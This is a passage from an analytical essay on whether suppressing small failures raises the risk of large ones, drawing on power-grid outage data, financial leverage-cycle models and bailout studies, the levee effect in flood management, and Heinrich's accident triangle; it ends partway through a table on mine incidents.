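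Hurricane Helene, however, caused 431 transmission outages in 2024, the most of any event in NERC's analysis, which begins in 2015. The previous record was 352, from Hurricane Irma in 2017. This doesn't show that suppressing small blackouts makes large ones more likely, because hurricanes break lines directly and preventing small blackouts doesn't make hurricanes more frequent. On the days with the most transmission outages in 2024, weather other than lightning affected more than six times as much capacity as any other cause.

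The winter figures show something like OPA's upgrade rule. After the storms of February 2021 and December 2022, NERC and others recommended ways to keep equipment running in extreme cold, and utilities have followed many of them. In January 2024 another large winter storm brought record low temperatures and high demand, and operators did not have to cut off any customers. The recommendations appear to have worked, although this was only one storm and NERC notes that the grid still had some trouble.

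NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) describes the transmission system as "demonstrably more reliable and resilient" and reports that outages are becoming shorter and less severe. This counts against the idea that upgrades have shifted risk from small blackouts to large ones. It doesn't rule out a slow rise in loading like the one in the 382-node run, which would not show up in outage figures until late.

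There is little direct evidence about loading. NERC's tables show that electricity use grew by 5.8% from 2020 to 2024, or about 1.4% a year, which is not far below the rate in OPA, while the length of high-voltage line grew by 4.0%. But the pandemic made use unusually low in 2020, and utilities can often carry more power on existing routes, so these figures at most justify measuring loading directly.

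Reserves have been shrinking more recently. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, NERC's 2026 edition found that the grid remained reliable in 2025 but had a smaller margin for error. Breakdowns kept conventional power stations offline 9.2% of the time, compared with the usual 7–8%. Twice, data centres suddenly cut demand by more than 1,000 megawatts, which can also destabilise a grid. Suppressing small blackouts explains none of this. Utility Dive notes that most large coal units are more than 40 years old. In OPA, thinner reserves would make blackouts more frequent but smaller, whereas NERC warns of more serious events. OPA is of limited use here because it has no large customers that disconnect without warning.

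A change in the tail may be easier to detect on the local, lower-voltage networks that deliver power to customers, because they have far more outages. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) proposes a measure based on the logarithm of the number of outages in each large event, so that one enormous storm doesn't dominate the average. The measure also gives the slope of the tail. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) applies logarithms to costs. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) extends the tail beyond the worst event on record, on the grounds that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

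A utility could estimate the slope before and after an upgrade programme. Suppose the exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.8, raising the share of large events that are at least ten times the minimum size from 10% to 16%. The utility would probably miss the change with 100 large events in each period, but would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting it with 300. It would also need to count large events per year to rule out a composition effect.

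## Finance: calm markets, borrowing and crises

In finance, the load is debt, which depends on how safe people feel, unlike dead wood or power flow. When losses have been rare, investors borrow more and lenders let them. Suppressing small losses could therefore increase debt just by making investors and lenders more confident.

People often conflate two claims. The first is that calm markets encourage borrowing, whatever caused the calm. The second is that governments and central banks, by rescuing banks from small crises, encourage the risk-taking that leads to large ones. The second claim is about actively suppressing small failures, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

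### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The American economist Hyman Minsky is the usual source for the idea that stability breeds instability. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, Minsky (1992) sorted borrowers by how well their income covers their debts. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and repay the loan out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to take out a new loan when the old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay the interest without borrowing more or selling assets.

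Suppose a company earns 8 a year and owes 100 at 5% interest. If it has a 25-year loan with equal instalments, it pays about 7.1 a year and is a hedge borrower. If it has a one-year loan, it pays 5 in interest, keeps 3, and has to borrow 100 again next year to repay the loan, so it is a speculative borrower. If the interest rate has risen to 9% by then, the company owes more interest than it earns and becomes a Ponzi borrower, even though its business hasn't changed.

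Minsky's first theorem is that an economy is stable under some mixes of borrowers and unstable under others. It tends to recover from disturbances when hedge borrowers dominate, and becomes more likely to amplify them as the share of speculative and Ponzi borrowers grows. His second theorem is that long periods of prosperity shift the mix towards speculative and Ponzi borrowers.

Minsky mostly asserts the second theorem rather than deriving it. His main reason is that banks are "merchants of debt" that profit by lending and keep inventing new ways to lend. The example suggests another reason. As long as new loans are easy to get, the owners keep 3 a year with the one-year loan and 0.9 with the 25-year loan, so after enough good years the cautious company with the 25-year loan looks badly run.

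In Minsky's account, the reversal can come without an outside shock, when the authorities raise interest rates to control inflation. Speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers quickly lose their remaining net worth. Both groups need cash, so they sell assets at the same time and prices collapse.

### How risk limits turn calm into debt

In a more recent version of the argument, calm markets allow firms to borrow more even if nobody becomes careless. Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity (its assets minus its debts). Many banks and funds limit their leverage using value at risk, an estimate of the loss they have only a small chance of exceeding. They usually base this estimate on recent price movements, so it falls when markets are calm and the limit allows more leverage.

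A fund whose assets are 10 times its equity would be wiped out by a 10% fall in their price. If daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily price changes) is 2%, that is a fall of five standard deviations. If volatility drops to 1%, the fund can borrow until its assets are 20 times its equity and still appear equally safe, because the 5% fall that would now wipe it out is also five standard deviations. But if volatility returns to 2% before the fund has cut its debts, a 5% fall is only two and a half standard deviations. If daily price changes followed a normal distribution, a fall of at least five standard deviations would happen about once in 14,000 years of trading, and one of at least two and a half about once in eight months.

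Real price changes have heavier tails than that, and a bank can allow for them. In the rule that Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, work with, a bank's target leverage is

λ = α/σ,

where σ is its estimate of volatility and α reflects its caution. To keep the chance of a fatal loss at 1%, α would be about 0.42 if price changes were normal and 0.14 under the heaviest tails they consider. (The fund in the example has an α of 0.2.) A cautious bank borrows less, but it still doubles its leverage whenever volatility halves.

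The limit does most of its damage when prices fall. Suppose the fund has equity of 1 million and assets of 20 million. If prices fall by 1%, it loses 200,000, which leaves assets of 19.8 million, equity of 0.8 million and leverage of almost 25. To get back to 20, it has to sell 3.8 million of assets, 19 times what it lost. If volatility has also risen back to 2%, the limit falls back to 10 and the fund has to sell 11.8 million, about 60% of its assets. One small fund could do this without noticeably affecting prices, but when many funds follow the same rule, their sales push prices down further and force more sales.

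### Crashes without large shocks

In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos simulated a market where ten funds buy an asset when its price falls below its underlying value, and other traders buy and sell almost at random. When the funds don't borrow, they steady the market by buying as the price falls, and price changes stay close to a normal distribution. A fund that has borrowed up to its limit must instead sell as the price falls.

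With a leverage limit of 10, large falls followed a power law in which a fall twice as large was only about six times as rare (about eight times for American shares). All the largest falls came when leverage was at its maximum. The random trading that set off the crashes was usually ordinary, as one would expect of a sandpile near its critical point.

Leverage also rose gradually between crashes. The funds that borrowed most earned most while nothing went wrong, so investors gave them more money. A crash then wiped them out, and the cautious funds dominated for a while. The heavy borrowers resemble the hares in Zhou and colleagues' forest model.

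Thurner and colleagues then had each lender tighten its leverage limit when recent volatility was high and relax it when volatility was low, but never above the old fixed limit. This rule protects a lender against a single borrower's failure, but for maximum leverage between 7 and 15, more funds defaulted than under the fixed limit. Since no fund could borrow more than before, the extra defaults must have come from lenders all demanding repayment during the same fall in prices, which made simultaneous failures more common.

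*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* narrows this result. In its 2026 simulation, leverage also produced heavy tails, but mainly where traders paid little attention to an asset's underlying value. Where they paid the least attention, the tail exponent fell from 6.5 without leverage to 2.3 at the highest level tested, so extreme moves became more common. Thurner and colleagues also attributed the clustering of turbulent days to leverage, but in this simulation the clustering hardly depended on it.

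Aymanns and Farmer ran the same simulated market twice, once with a bank that adjusted its borrowing to recent volatility and once with a bank that left its debts alone. With the passive bank, price movements were modest and irregular. With the active bank, prices repeatedly rose gradually and then collapsed, and the bank's estimate of risk was lowest just before each crash.

In a follow-up, *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) roughly fitted a similar model to market data. The model produced a calm build-up followed by a crash every 10 to 15 years. They compare the calm phase to the "Great Moderation", the quiet decades before the 2008 crisis, and note that American securities dealers halved their leverage within a quarter once the crisis began. They also acknowledge that nobody can prove the cycle caused the crisis. The housing crash may have been only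 the trigger, but in a model this simple any shock could trigger a crash.

### The volatility paradox

The banks in these models look only at the past. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, everyone foresees the possibility of a crisis and plans for it. "Experts" use capital more productively than households do, and finance it partly with debt. Small losses do little harm, because the experts keep a buffer of their own wealth. After large losses they have to sell capital to households, which lowers its price and causes further losses. Like Danielsson and Shin, Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this self-generated risk endogenous.

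They then reduced the outside risk to see whether the endogenous risk would disappear. In the table, a crisis is any time households hold some of the capital, and peak total risk is the sum of the two rows above it.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Peak endogenous risk | 6.6% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Peak total risk | 16.6% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of time in crisis | 14.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
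| Expected time from normal conditions to a crisis | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 3.1 |

When outside risk falls a hundredfold, the peak of endogenous risk barely changes, a result known as the volatility paradox. Experts respond to the lower outside risk by paying out more of their profits and keeping a thinner buffer, so a smaller shock is enough to start asset sales.

The table gives little support to the claim, sometimes based on the paradox, that calm makes crises worse. Peak endogenous risk rises as outside risk falls from 10% to 5%, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Peak total risk and the time spent in crisis both fall throughout the table as outside risk falls. The results come closer to the claim at the lowest levels of outside risk. When outside risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the economy spends about as much time in crisis but gets from normal conditions to a crisis more than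 eight times sooner, which suggests that crises become more frequent and shorter.

In another of their experiments, which comes closer to suppressing small failures, experts can insure one another against individual bad luck, as banks do with securitised loans and credit derivatives. This prevents isolated losses, but it also encourages experts to keep smaller buffers and borrow more, which makes the whole system less stable. Making borrowing more expensive reduces endogenous risk but also lowers investment.

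### Two centuries of calm and crises

In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) studied the effect of calm markets using stock prices from 60 countries, some going back to 1800, and a list of 259 banking crises. For each country and year, they measured the volatility of monthly returns and compared it with a slow-moving trend calculated only from earlier years. They treated volatility above and below the trend as separate predictors, and controlled for income, inflation, public debt, political institutions and recent crises.

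Once they had made these allowances, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but unusual calm did. When volatility had averaged one percentage point below its trend over the previous five years, the probability of a crisis starting that year was 1.01 percentage points higher. That is an increase of about a third on the average country's 2.9% chance of a crisis in any year. The effect was weaker for calm over a single year (0.64 points) and over ten years (0.84). Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few quiet years to change their expectations, and that after a decade the quiet no longer seems unusual.

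Low volatility was a fairly good warning sign of a crisis. Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, a model using only low volatility would rank the crisis year as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a smaller set of countries, a model using both low volatility and credit growth would do so 85% of the time.

Danielsson and colleagues also tested the steps between calm and crisis. In 37 countries since the 1960s, credit booms tended to follow long calm periods. In 31 countries since the 1980s, so did high leverage in the financial sector, though that test had only 118 observations. These results matter more for Minsky's argument than the link between calm and crises does, because they track the build-up of debt.

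The link does not appear in every period or group of countries. Danielsson and colleagues found no significant effect before 1914. They point out that stock markets then mattered much less to the economy and that most banks were partnerships whose owners had their own money at risk. They also found no significant effect in 24 mostly rich countries from 1967 to 2006, using either of two lists of crises, but that test was weak because crises were rare in the group. In the wider sample, the effect was significant from 1985 to 2006 and more than twice as large in developed countries as in emerging ones.

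The direction of cause is also uncertain. A credit boom pushes prices up steadily and may itself keep markets calm, so the calm could be a result of rising debt as well as a cause of it. The study is decent evidence that calm makes crises more frequent, but it counts how many crises begin without measuring how severe they are. It also doesn't examine how the calm came about, so it cannot show that preventing small crises causes larger ones.

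### Rescues and moral hazard

The argument against rescues is based on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank has 5 of its owners' money and 95 of deposits. It can make a safe investment that gains 3, or a risky one that gains 8 nine times out of ten and loses 60 one time in ten. The risky investment is worse on average, because its expected gain is only 1.2. But the owners can lose only their 5, so if depositors don't react, the owners' expected gain from the risky investment is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.7, and they will choose it.

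Uninsured depositors who understood the gamble would want about 6.1 in extra interest to make up for the 55 they might lose. The owners would then expect to gain only 1.2, so the safe investment would be better for them. Insured depositors have no reason to ask for the extra interest. An insurer that charged the bank in proportion to its risk would restore the incentive to invest safely, but only if it could see the risk. A bank that expects a government bailout is in a similar position, except that its other lenders may also stop checking its risks.

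A bank failure can spread, so none of this shows that rescues do harm overall. If a weak bank's failure would lead depositors to run on sound banks, a loan that saves the weak bank may prevent a large crisis as well as the small failure.

The best evidence on that point comes from Mississippi, which Congress divided between two districts when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. During the Depression, the Atlanta Fed lent freely to troubled banks in the southern half of the state, while the St. Louis Fed, in the north, believed it should not. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, found that banks on the Atlanta side failed at lower rates, especially during the panic of autumn 1930. Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, extended the comparison to counties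 along the whole border of the Atlanta district and found that the Atlanta Fed's support reduced bank suspensions by 32 to 48%.

The St. Louis policy was the banking equivalent of letting fires burn, and it led to more bank failures. The border allows a much better comparison between places with and without suppression than anything available for wildfires or power grids. But the comparison covers only a short period, because federal deposit insurance reached both sides of the border in 1934, and moral hazard takes years to develop.

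*The Safety Net* (Ferguson, Kornejew and colleagues, 2023) traces central banks' balance sheets in 17 economies over 400 years. It finds that emergency lending made crises considerably less severe, but that the risk of another boom and bust was higher afterwards. Central banks tend to step in when a crisis is bad, which makes their help look useless or harmful. To correct for this, the study used the beliefs about intervention that central bankers already held before the crisis.

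Whether rescues are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce the cost of each crisis and how much more frequent they make crises. If they cut the cost of each crisis by a fifth, crises would have to become 25% more frequent to cancel the benefit, or twice as frequent if they cut it by half.

Studies of deposit insurance and bailouts also suggest that protecting banks can make them riskier. In *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?*, Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) found that banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk in the years before 2008 but were safer during the crisis. The net effect over the whole period was harmful. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) used regional politics in Germany to separate banks' expectations of rescue from their actual condition. A large increase in those expectations raised the probability that a bank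 would get into serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%.

The studies show that moral hazard exists and can be measured, but they provide much less evidence about the largest crises. Minsky, who is often quoted against intervention, thought that governments had made a collapse like that of 1929–33 much less likely, because their deficits support business profits when investment falls. He expected inflation as a result.

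### Buffers that rise in good times

If calm markets encourage banks to borrow more, regulators could make banks build up equity during calm periods and let them use it afterwards. The international Basel III rules, first agreed in 2010, include such a buffer. National regulators can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. They normally do so when credit is growing unusually fast compared with the economy, and they can drop the requirement in a downturn.

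If a bank with assets of 100 normally needs equity of at least 10% of its assets and then loses 2.5, the outcome depends on whether it had built a buffer and whether the regulator releases that buffer.

| | Equity before the loss | Equity after | Assets it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Buffer of 2.5, released | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Buffer of 2.5, still required | 12.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

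A buffer prevents few forced sales if the bank is not allowed to use it. Brunnermeier and Sannikov favour buffers that banks can use for much the same reason, warning that an ordinary capital requirement may bind in a downturn while doing little to restrain borrowing in good times.

The leverage-cycle models give less support to rules that let banks borrow more when markets are turbulent, reversing the usual link with volatility. In Aymanns and Farmer's simulations, such a rule removed the cycle only if banks were not taking too much risk to begin with. Low fixed limits on leverage also worked, but above some level of leverage the market was unstable under any rule.

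In the follow-up, Aymanns and colleagues judged each policy by the size of the largest losses at a given average leverage. The conventional rule, that a bank should cut its borrowing as volatility rises, is best when outside shocks are large, banks are a small part of the market and leverage is low, because the bank's sales then hardly move prices and the danger it is avoiding is real. When banks are large or heavily indebted, something close to constant leverage is better. A rule that lets leverage rise too much with volatility creates a cycle of its own. These results apply to limits tied to volatility, though, whereas Basel III's buffer is tied to credit.

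They also found that systemic risk fell dramatically when banks adjusted their leverage more slowly. Artificial intelligence may increase that risk. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, argue that AI systems could smooth out small day-to-day fluctuations by responding to them quickly, yet make crises more intense. If the systems at many firms calculate at the same moment that it is best to sell or withdraw money, a run that used to take days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours. This prediction is based on how such systems would respond to one another, and no crisis has yet tested it.

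## Levees and floods

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. It stops the smaller, more frequent floods, and after enough years without a flood, people start to build on the land behind it. A flood that overtops the levee then does more damage because more has been built there. Geographers call this the levee effect, or the safe development paradox.

The idea goes back to the American geographer Gilbert White, whose thesis, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, appeared in 1945. White objected to relying so heavily on levees and dams, and wanted governments to keep buildings off floodplains as well. The Association of State Floodplain Managers, in *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

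The number of people and buildings exposed to floods can grow behind a levee while the river behaves exactly as it always has. New housing doesn't make the river rise, whereas fuel building up in a forest or investors taking on debt in calm markets makes a large fire or a crash more likely.

### When a levee still pays

Suppose that, without a levee, every flood of at least the 1-in-10-year size causes 1 unit of damage. The chance of such a flood is 10% in any year, so the expected yearly loss is 0.1 units. A levee that holds back every flood smaller than the 1-in-100-year flood cuts the chance of damage to 1% a year. If exposure behind the levee grows by a factor of E, each flood that gets through causes E units of damage, and the expected yearly loss is 0.01 × E. The levee therefore reduces expected losses as long as E is below 10.

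At E = 5, the size claim is true because each disaster is five times as bad, but the loss claim is false because the expected loss has halved. Floods above the 1-in-100-year level are as frequent as before, but floods that do damage above 2, which used to be impossible, now happen about once a century.

The break-even point depends on how strong the levee is. The table is based on the assumption that exposure grows 2% a year faster with the levee than without it.

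| Largest flood the levee holds | Break-even E | Years to reach it | Chance of a larger flood within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-50-year | 5 | 81 | 64% |
| 1-in-100-year | 10 | 116 | 39% |
| 1-in-1,000-year | 100 | 233 | 5% |
| 1-in-10,000-year | 1,000 | 349 | 0.5% |

Two per cent is a generous assumption, because *Framing the Challenge of Urban Flooding in the United States* (National Academies, 2019) gives about that figure for all urban growth on American floodplains, and much of that growth would have happened without levees. Only the extra growth counts towards E, so if property behind a levee grows sixfold but would have grown threefold anyway, E is 2.

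It is therefore hard to argue that very strong levees raise average losses. *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015) says that protection in the Netherlands makes the probability of flooding nearly zero. It also lists the country as an example of the levee effect, because exposure there has grown greatly since 1954, and warns that a flood could lead to societal collapse. But exposure could hardly grow enough to cancel a thousandfold cut in the frequency of floods. The worry about Dutch levees must be that some losses are too large to accept even when they are very rare. The risk-averse forester in the tolerance models accepts a lower yield for the same reason.

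The calculation leaves out several drawbacks of levees. They cost money to build and maintain, they can break before the water reaches the top, and the water behind a broken levee may be deep and fast. If a levee designed for the 1-in-100-year flood fails once in 50 years on average, the break-even E falls from 10 to 5. The calculation also leaves out what people gain from living and working on the protected land.

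### Models of people and rivers

E is an input to the calculation. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built a model in which E results from people's decisions. A village called WetTown starts 2,000 metres from a river and grows faster the closer it is to the water. After a flood, the villagers raise their levee if they can afford to and the damage was greater than the cost. They also become more aware of the risk and put new buildings farther from the river, but half of that awareness fades in about 15 years.

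The simulation runs the same 2,000-year series of natural high waters at three levee prices. When levees are too expensive, every high water floods the village but does moderate damage. When levees are cheap, most high waters do no damage and a few are catastrophic. At the middle price, the village floods often until about year 700, when it can first afford a levee. After that, floods are rare but catastrophic.

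The model gives two reasons for the catastrophes. The village moves closer to the river, and the levee raises the water by half its own height. A flood destroys a share of the village equal to

1 − exp(−w/0.01D),

where w is the water level and D is the distance from the river, both in metres. Suppose the natural high water is 5 metres. With no levee and the village at 2,000 metres, the flood destroys 22%. If there is an 8-metre levee, the water rises to 9 metres and goes over the top, destroying 36% of the village, or 59% if the village has moved in to 1,000 metres. But if the levee didn't raise the water, it would have held and the village would have lost nothing.

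So WetTown's disasters do not come from exposure alone. Levees can raise water levels outside the model too, by stopping a river from spreading out and forcing the same flow through a narrower space. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite a study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa which found that levees had raised high water considerably, and they report the same for the Po in Italy. A levee can therefore increase load as well as exposure, though it doesn't have to.

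Catastrophic floods also don't necessarily leave the village worse off. The village with cheap levees grew the least of the three when levees lost half their height every 200 years or so, but it grew the most when they lost only about 5%, even though its rare floods did more damage.

The 2015 model is simpler and gives memory a larger role. People with no memory of floods fill the floodplain completely, and the population density they will tolerate falls as memory increases. Di Baldassarre and colleagues compared a society that responds to floods only by thinning out its floodplain with one that also builds levees, as floods became larger and more frequent. The society without levees lost between 5% and 25% in each flood. The one with levees had no damage for about 90 years and then lost around 70% in one flood. Memory in the model halves about every 12 years, so less than 1% of it was left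 by then.

Seven losses of 10% add up to one loss of 70%, so the comparison doesn't show that the society with levees lost more in total. Di Baldassarre and colleagues argue that one huge loss is worse, because recovery takes much longer once losses exceed about 60%. They present both models as ways to explore plausible ideas, not as predictions for any real place.

### Separating the levee from ordinary growth

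A town that has grown since it got a levee might have grown anyway. People like living near rivers, and governments may build levees where they expect growth. Growth can also lead to a levee. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, quote a 1977 argument by the economists Kydland and Prescott that people build on a floodplain because they know the government will protect them once enough houses are there.

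Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, compared urban growth behind thousands of American levee systems with growth in the surrounding counties, before and after construction. They used about 70 years of annual land-use data. After construction, growth behind levees accelerated more than growth in the surrounding counties, particularly in the central and western United States, although in some counties growth slowed. The comparison accounts for anything that speeds up growth across a whole county, but not for a boom that would have happened only along the river even without the levee.

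Ouazad and Kahn compared city neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the boundaries of officially protected areas from 1940 to 2010. Natural flood risk changes gradually with height above the river, but official protection begins at a line on a map, so neighbourhoods on either side of the line should otherwise be similar. The period covers the huge levee programme that began with the Flood Control Act of 1936. In 1940, houses in the areas that levees now protect were worth 15–21% less than those just outside, but they later caught up.

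The results for population are less clear. Comparisons at the boundary generally show leveed neighbourhoods becoming denser. A comparison with the rest of each county shows them having more people and housing for about four decades, then fewer by 2000 and 2010. The rise in house prices doesn't establish that more is exposed to floods, because part of it probably reflects the value of safer land, which a flood does not destroy.

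In Bangladesh, the Jamuna River has had a levee along only its right bank since the 1960s. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared a district on each side. Over about 30 years, population density rose by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side, to 1,730, and by 10 a year on the unprotected side, to 1,100. The protected district had more people to begin with, so the difference in percentage growth is smaller. The figures imply growth of about 62% with the levee and 38% without it, which makes E about 1.2 if the levee caused the whole difference. Property may have grown faster than population, but an E of 1.2 is far below 10.

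In *When risk reduction backfires*, Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 case studies and judged that 69.6% gave conclusive evidence of a levee effect, while 5.4% found it absent or offset. However, 42.9% of the studies looked only at exposure. Fusinato and colleagues argue that growth behind a levee isn't enough to confirm the effect, because it doesn't show how well people are prepared. Researchers may also choose to study places where they already suspect an effect.

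Evidence from measured losses is more favorable to levees. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) estimates that levees in American metropolitan areas reduced flood losses by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder, more than any other measure it compares. Loss records can overstate the benefit of levees, because a few decades of data may include hardly any floods large enough to overtop them. Still, none of these studies shows that exposure has grown enough for levees to increase total losses in general.

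### New Orleans before 2005

Writers on the levee effect cite New Orleans more often than any other case. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government planned a better levee system. According to figures from the planning researcher Raymond Burby, quoted in Beatley's *Planning for Coastal Resilience* (2009), protecting existing development provided only 21% of the benefits needed to justify the project. The other 79% would come from new development that the levees made possible, so growth in exposure was largely the purpose of the project. If benefits were roughly proportional to the property protected, the planners were counting on the levees eventually protecting nearly five times as much property as already existed there.

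By 2000, about 417,000 of New Orleans's 485,000 residents lived less than a metre above sea level, according to *Population in floodplains or close to sea level increased in US*. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about four-fifths of the built-up area on the east bank of the Mississippi and the homes of nearly two-thirds of residents. More than 1,600 people died in the area, according to *Business Return in New Orleans*.

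Burby argues in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that federal efforts to make such places safer greatly increased the potential for catastrophic damage. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2006) similarly conclude that flood defences reduced the harm from frequent events while exposure to rare ones grew. The evidence here for the size claim is good. The loss claim is harder to judge, because testing it would require estimating the floods that the levees stopped over 40 years and what people would have built without them.

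Besides the problem of exposure, some levees gave way from below, while water overtopped others. The ground is also sinking, which makes a storm of the same strength more dangerous over time. *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections* (2017) uses an average height of 4.88 metres for the levee ring around north-central New Orleans, with a base 1.22 metres below local sea level, so the bottom quarter of the levee's height is below the sea.

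### Losing the experience of small floods

People learn from small floods which streets flood first and what to move upstairs, and officials find out whether the warnings work. The Meuse flooded in 1993 and again in 1995, and Di Baldassarre and colleagues report that the second flood did much less damage although it was about as large. They also cite interviews with 400 people in flood-prone parts of the Alps, of whom 90% named past floods as the main source of their awareness and only 5% mentioned official information.

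If experience matters this much, people behind a levee should cope worse when a flood does reach them. Ferdous and colleagues tested this after the record flood of 2017 on the Jamuna. In rural areas, 3 people per 100,000 died on the protected side and 1 per 100,000 on the unprotected side. In two towns on the protected side, the rates were 2 where the levee was stronger and 1 where it was weaker. Similar proportions of the protected and unprotected land had flooded. But these rates amount to roughly ten deaths across all four places, so chance could easily explain the difference. Ferdous and colleagues also advise caution, partly because literacy differed between the areas.

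Experience does not always keep people away from danger, either. The number of New Orleans residents living less than a metre above sea level fell to 289,000 by 2010, but many of those who left had lost their homes and had little choice. *Creeping disaster along the U.S. coastline* found that places on the southern coasts of the United States kept growing denser despite repeated hurricanes. The models may therefore overstate how much remembering the last flood would deter people from settling in dangerous areas.

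### Building rules, insurance and room for rivers

The simplest remedy is to limit what people build behind the levee, which keeps E low. Ding and colleagues found signs that the levee effect in the United States has gradually reversed, and they credit laws and regulations. But in *Unnatural Disaster* (2008), Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that floodplain management ends behind any levee that meets the requirements of the federal flood insurance programme. Developers can then build as if the floodplain no longer existed.

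In the United States, building restrictions and insurance requirements depend on whether land lies inside the official 100-year floodplain. A house just outside the boundary may be almost as likely to flood as one just inside. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) argue in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* that this boundary encourages development in and near flood-prone areas.

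Insurance can partly replace the lost experience of floods if the premium reflects the remaining risk. Suppose a flood that overtops a 1-in-100-year levee would do $200,000 of damage to a house. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, and an owner who has to pay a premium of about that size is reminded of the risk every year, even if the last flood was 60 years ago. Owners lose that reminder if premiums are subsidised or insurance isn't required.

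Governments can also choose more carefully where to put levees. In simulations of St Louis, Ouazad and Kahn found that protecting dense districts near the centre was better than the actual system, which also covers thinly populated land. House prices behind the levees rose by 7% instead of 19%, and the city spread out less. They also found that a government able to commit to a long-term plan would build levees and then let them gradually decay, so that fewer people would move in expecting permanent protection. A government that couldn't commit built a much larger system and attracted three to four times as many people to the floodplain.

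Some countries have started to let rivers flood more land. *Giving rivers room to move* (Question of Cities) mentions the Dutch "Room for the River" programme, which dates from the mid-1990s, and a similar strategy in England. Lowering a levee or moving it back lets a flood spread over fields, which can reduce the water level downstream and undo some of the rise that levees cause. Moving a levee back also keeps buildings off the land between the river and the new levee, though people can still build behind it.

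## Workplace injuries and fatal accidents

Many workplace safety managers believe that small and large failures have the same causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich used insurers' records to analyse about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

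The triangle is still widely used. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* (2024) lists British railways, German industry and Australian mining among the sectors that study near misses and minor accidents to find faults that might cause serious accidents. But nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the original data are not available. Yorio and Moore (2018) report in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that critics also consider the categories too vague for anyone to repeat the study.

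### A ratio is not a cause

Minor injuries outnumber serious ones almost everywhere, though the ratio varies by company. This pattern doesn't show that reducing minor injuries will save lives. That happens only if minor and serious injuries share causes and the company removes those shared causes.

Suppose a site has 100 accidents a year. Ninety are cuts and slips, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and ten involve vehicles, each with a 1 in 500 chance. The table shows four ways the site could report far fewer accidents.

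| | Reported accidents per year | Expected deaths per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 100 | 20.9 |
| Accidents of both kinds halve | 50 | 10.5 |
| Only cuts and slips halve | 55 | 20.5 |
| Nothing changes, but workers hide half the cuts and slips | 55 | 20.9 |
| Cuts and slips halve, but vehicle accidents rise from 10 to 12 | 57 | 24.5 |

Heinrich's followers expect minor and fatal accidents both to halve, because they share causes. If the causes are independent, a campaign against cuts and slips barely changes the number of fatal accidents. Deaths per reported accident then rise by nearly 80%, but only because there are fewer minor accidents. The last two rows show what can happen when reporting or attention shifts. Accidents that are hidden can no longer serve as warnings, and deaths become more likely if supervisors neglect vehicles to concentrate on cuts. Moving a fixed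 budget has a similar effect in highly optimized tolerance.

A manager who sees only reported accidents could not tell the last three rows apart and might mistake any of them for the first kind of success.

### Tests in mines, airlines and construction

Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine that had more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table gives the factor by which each extra incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

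| Type of incident | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
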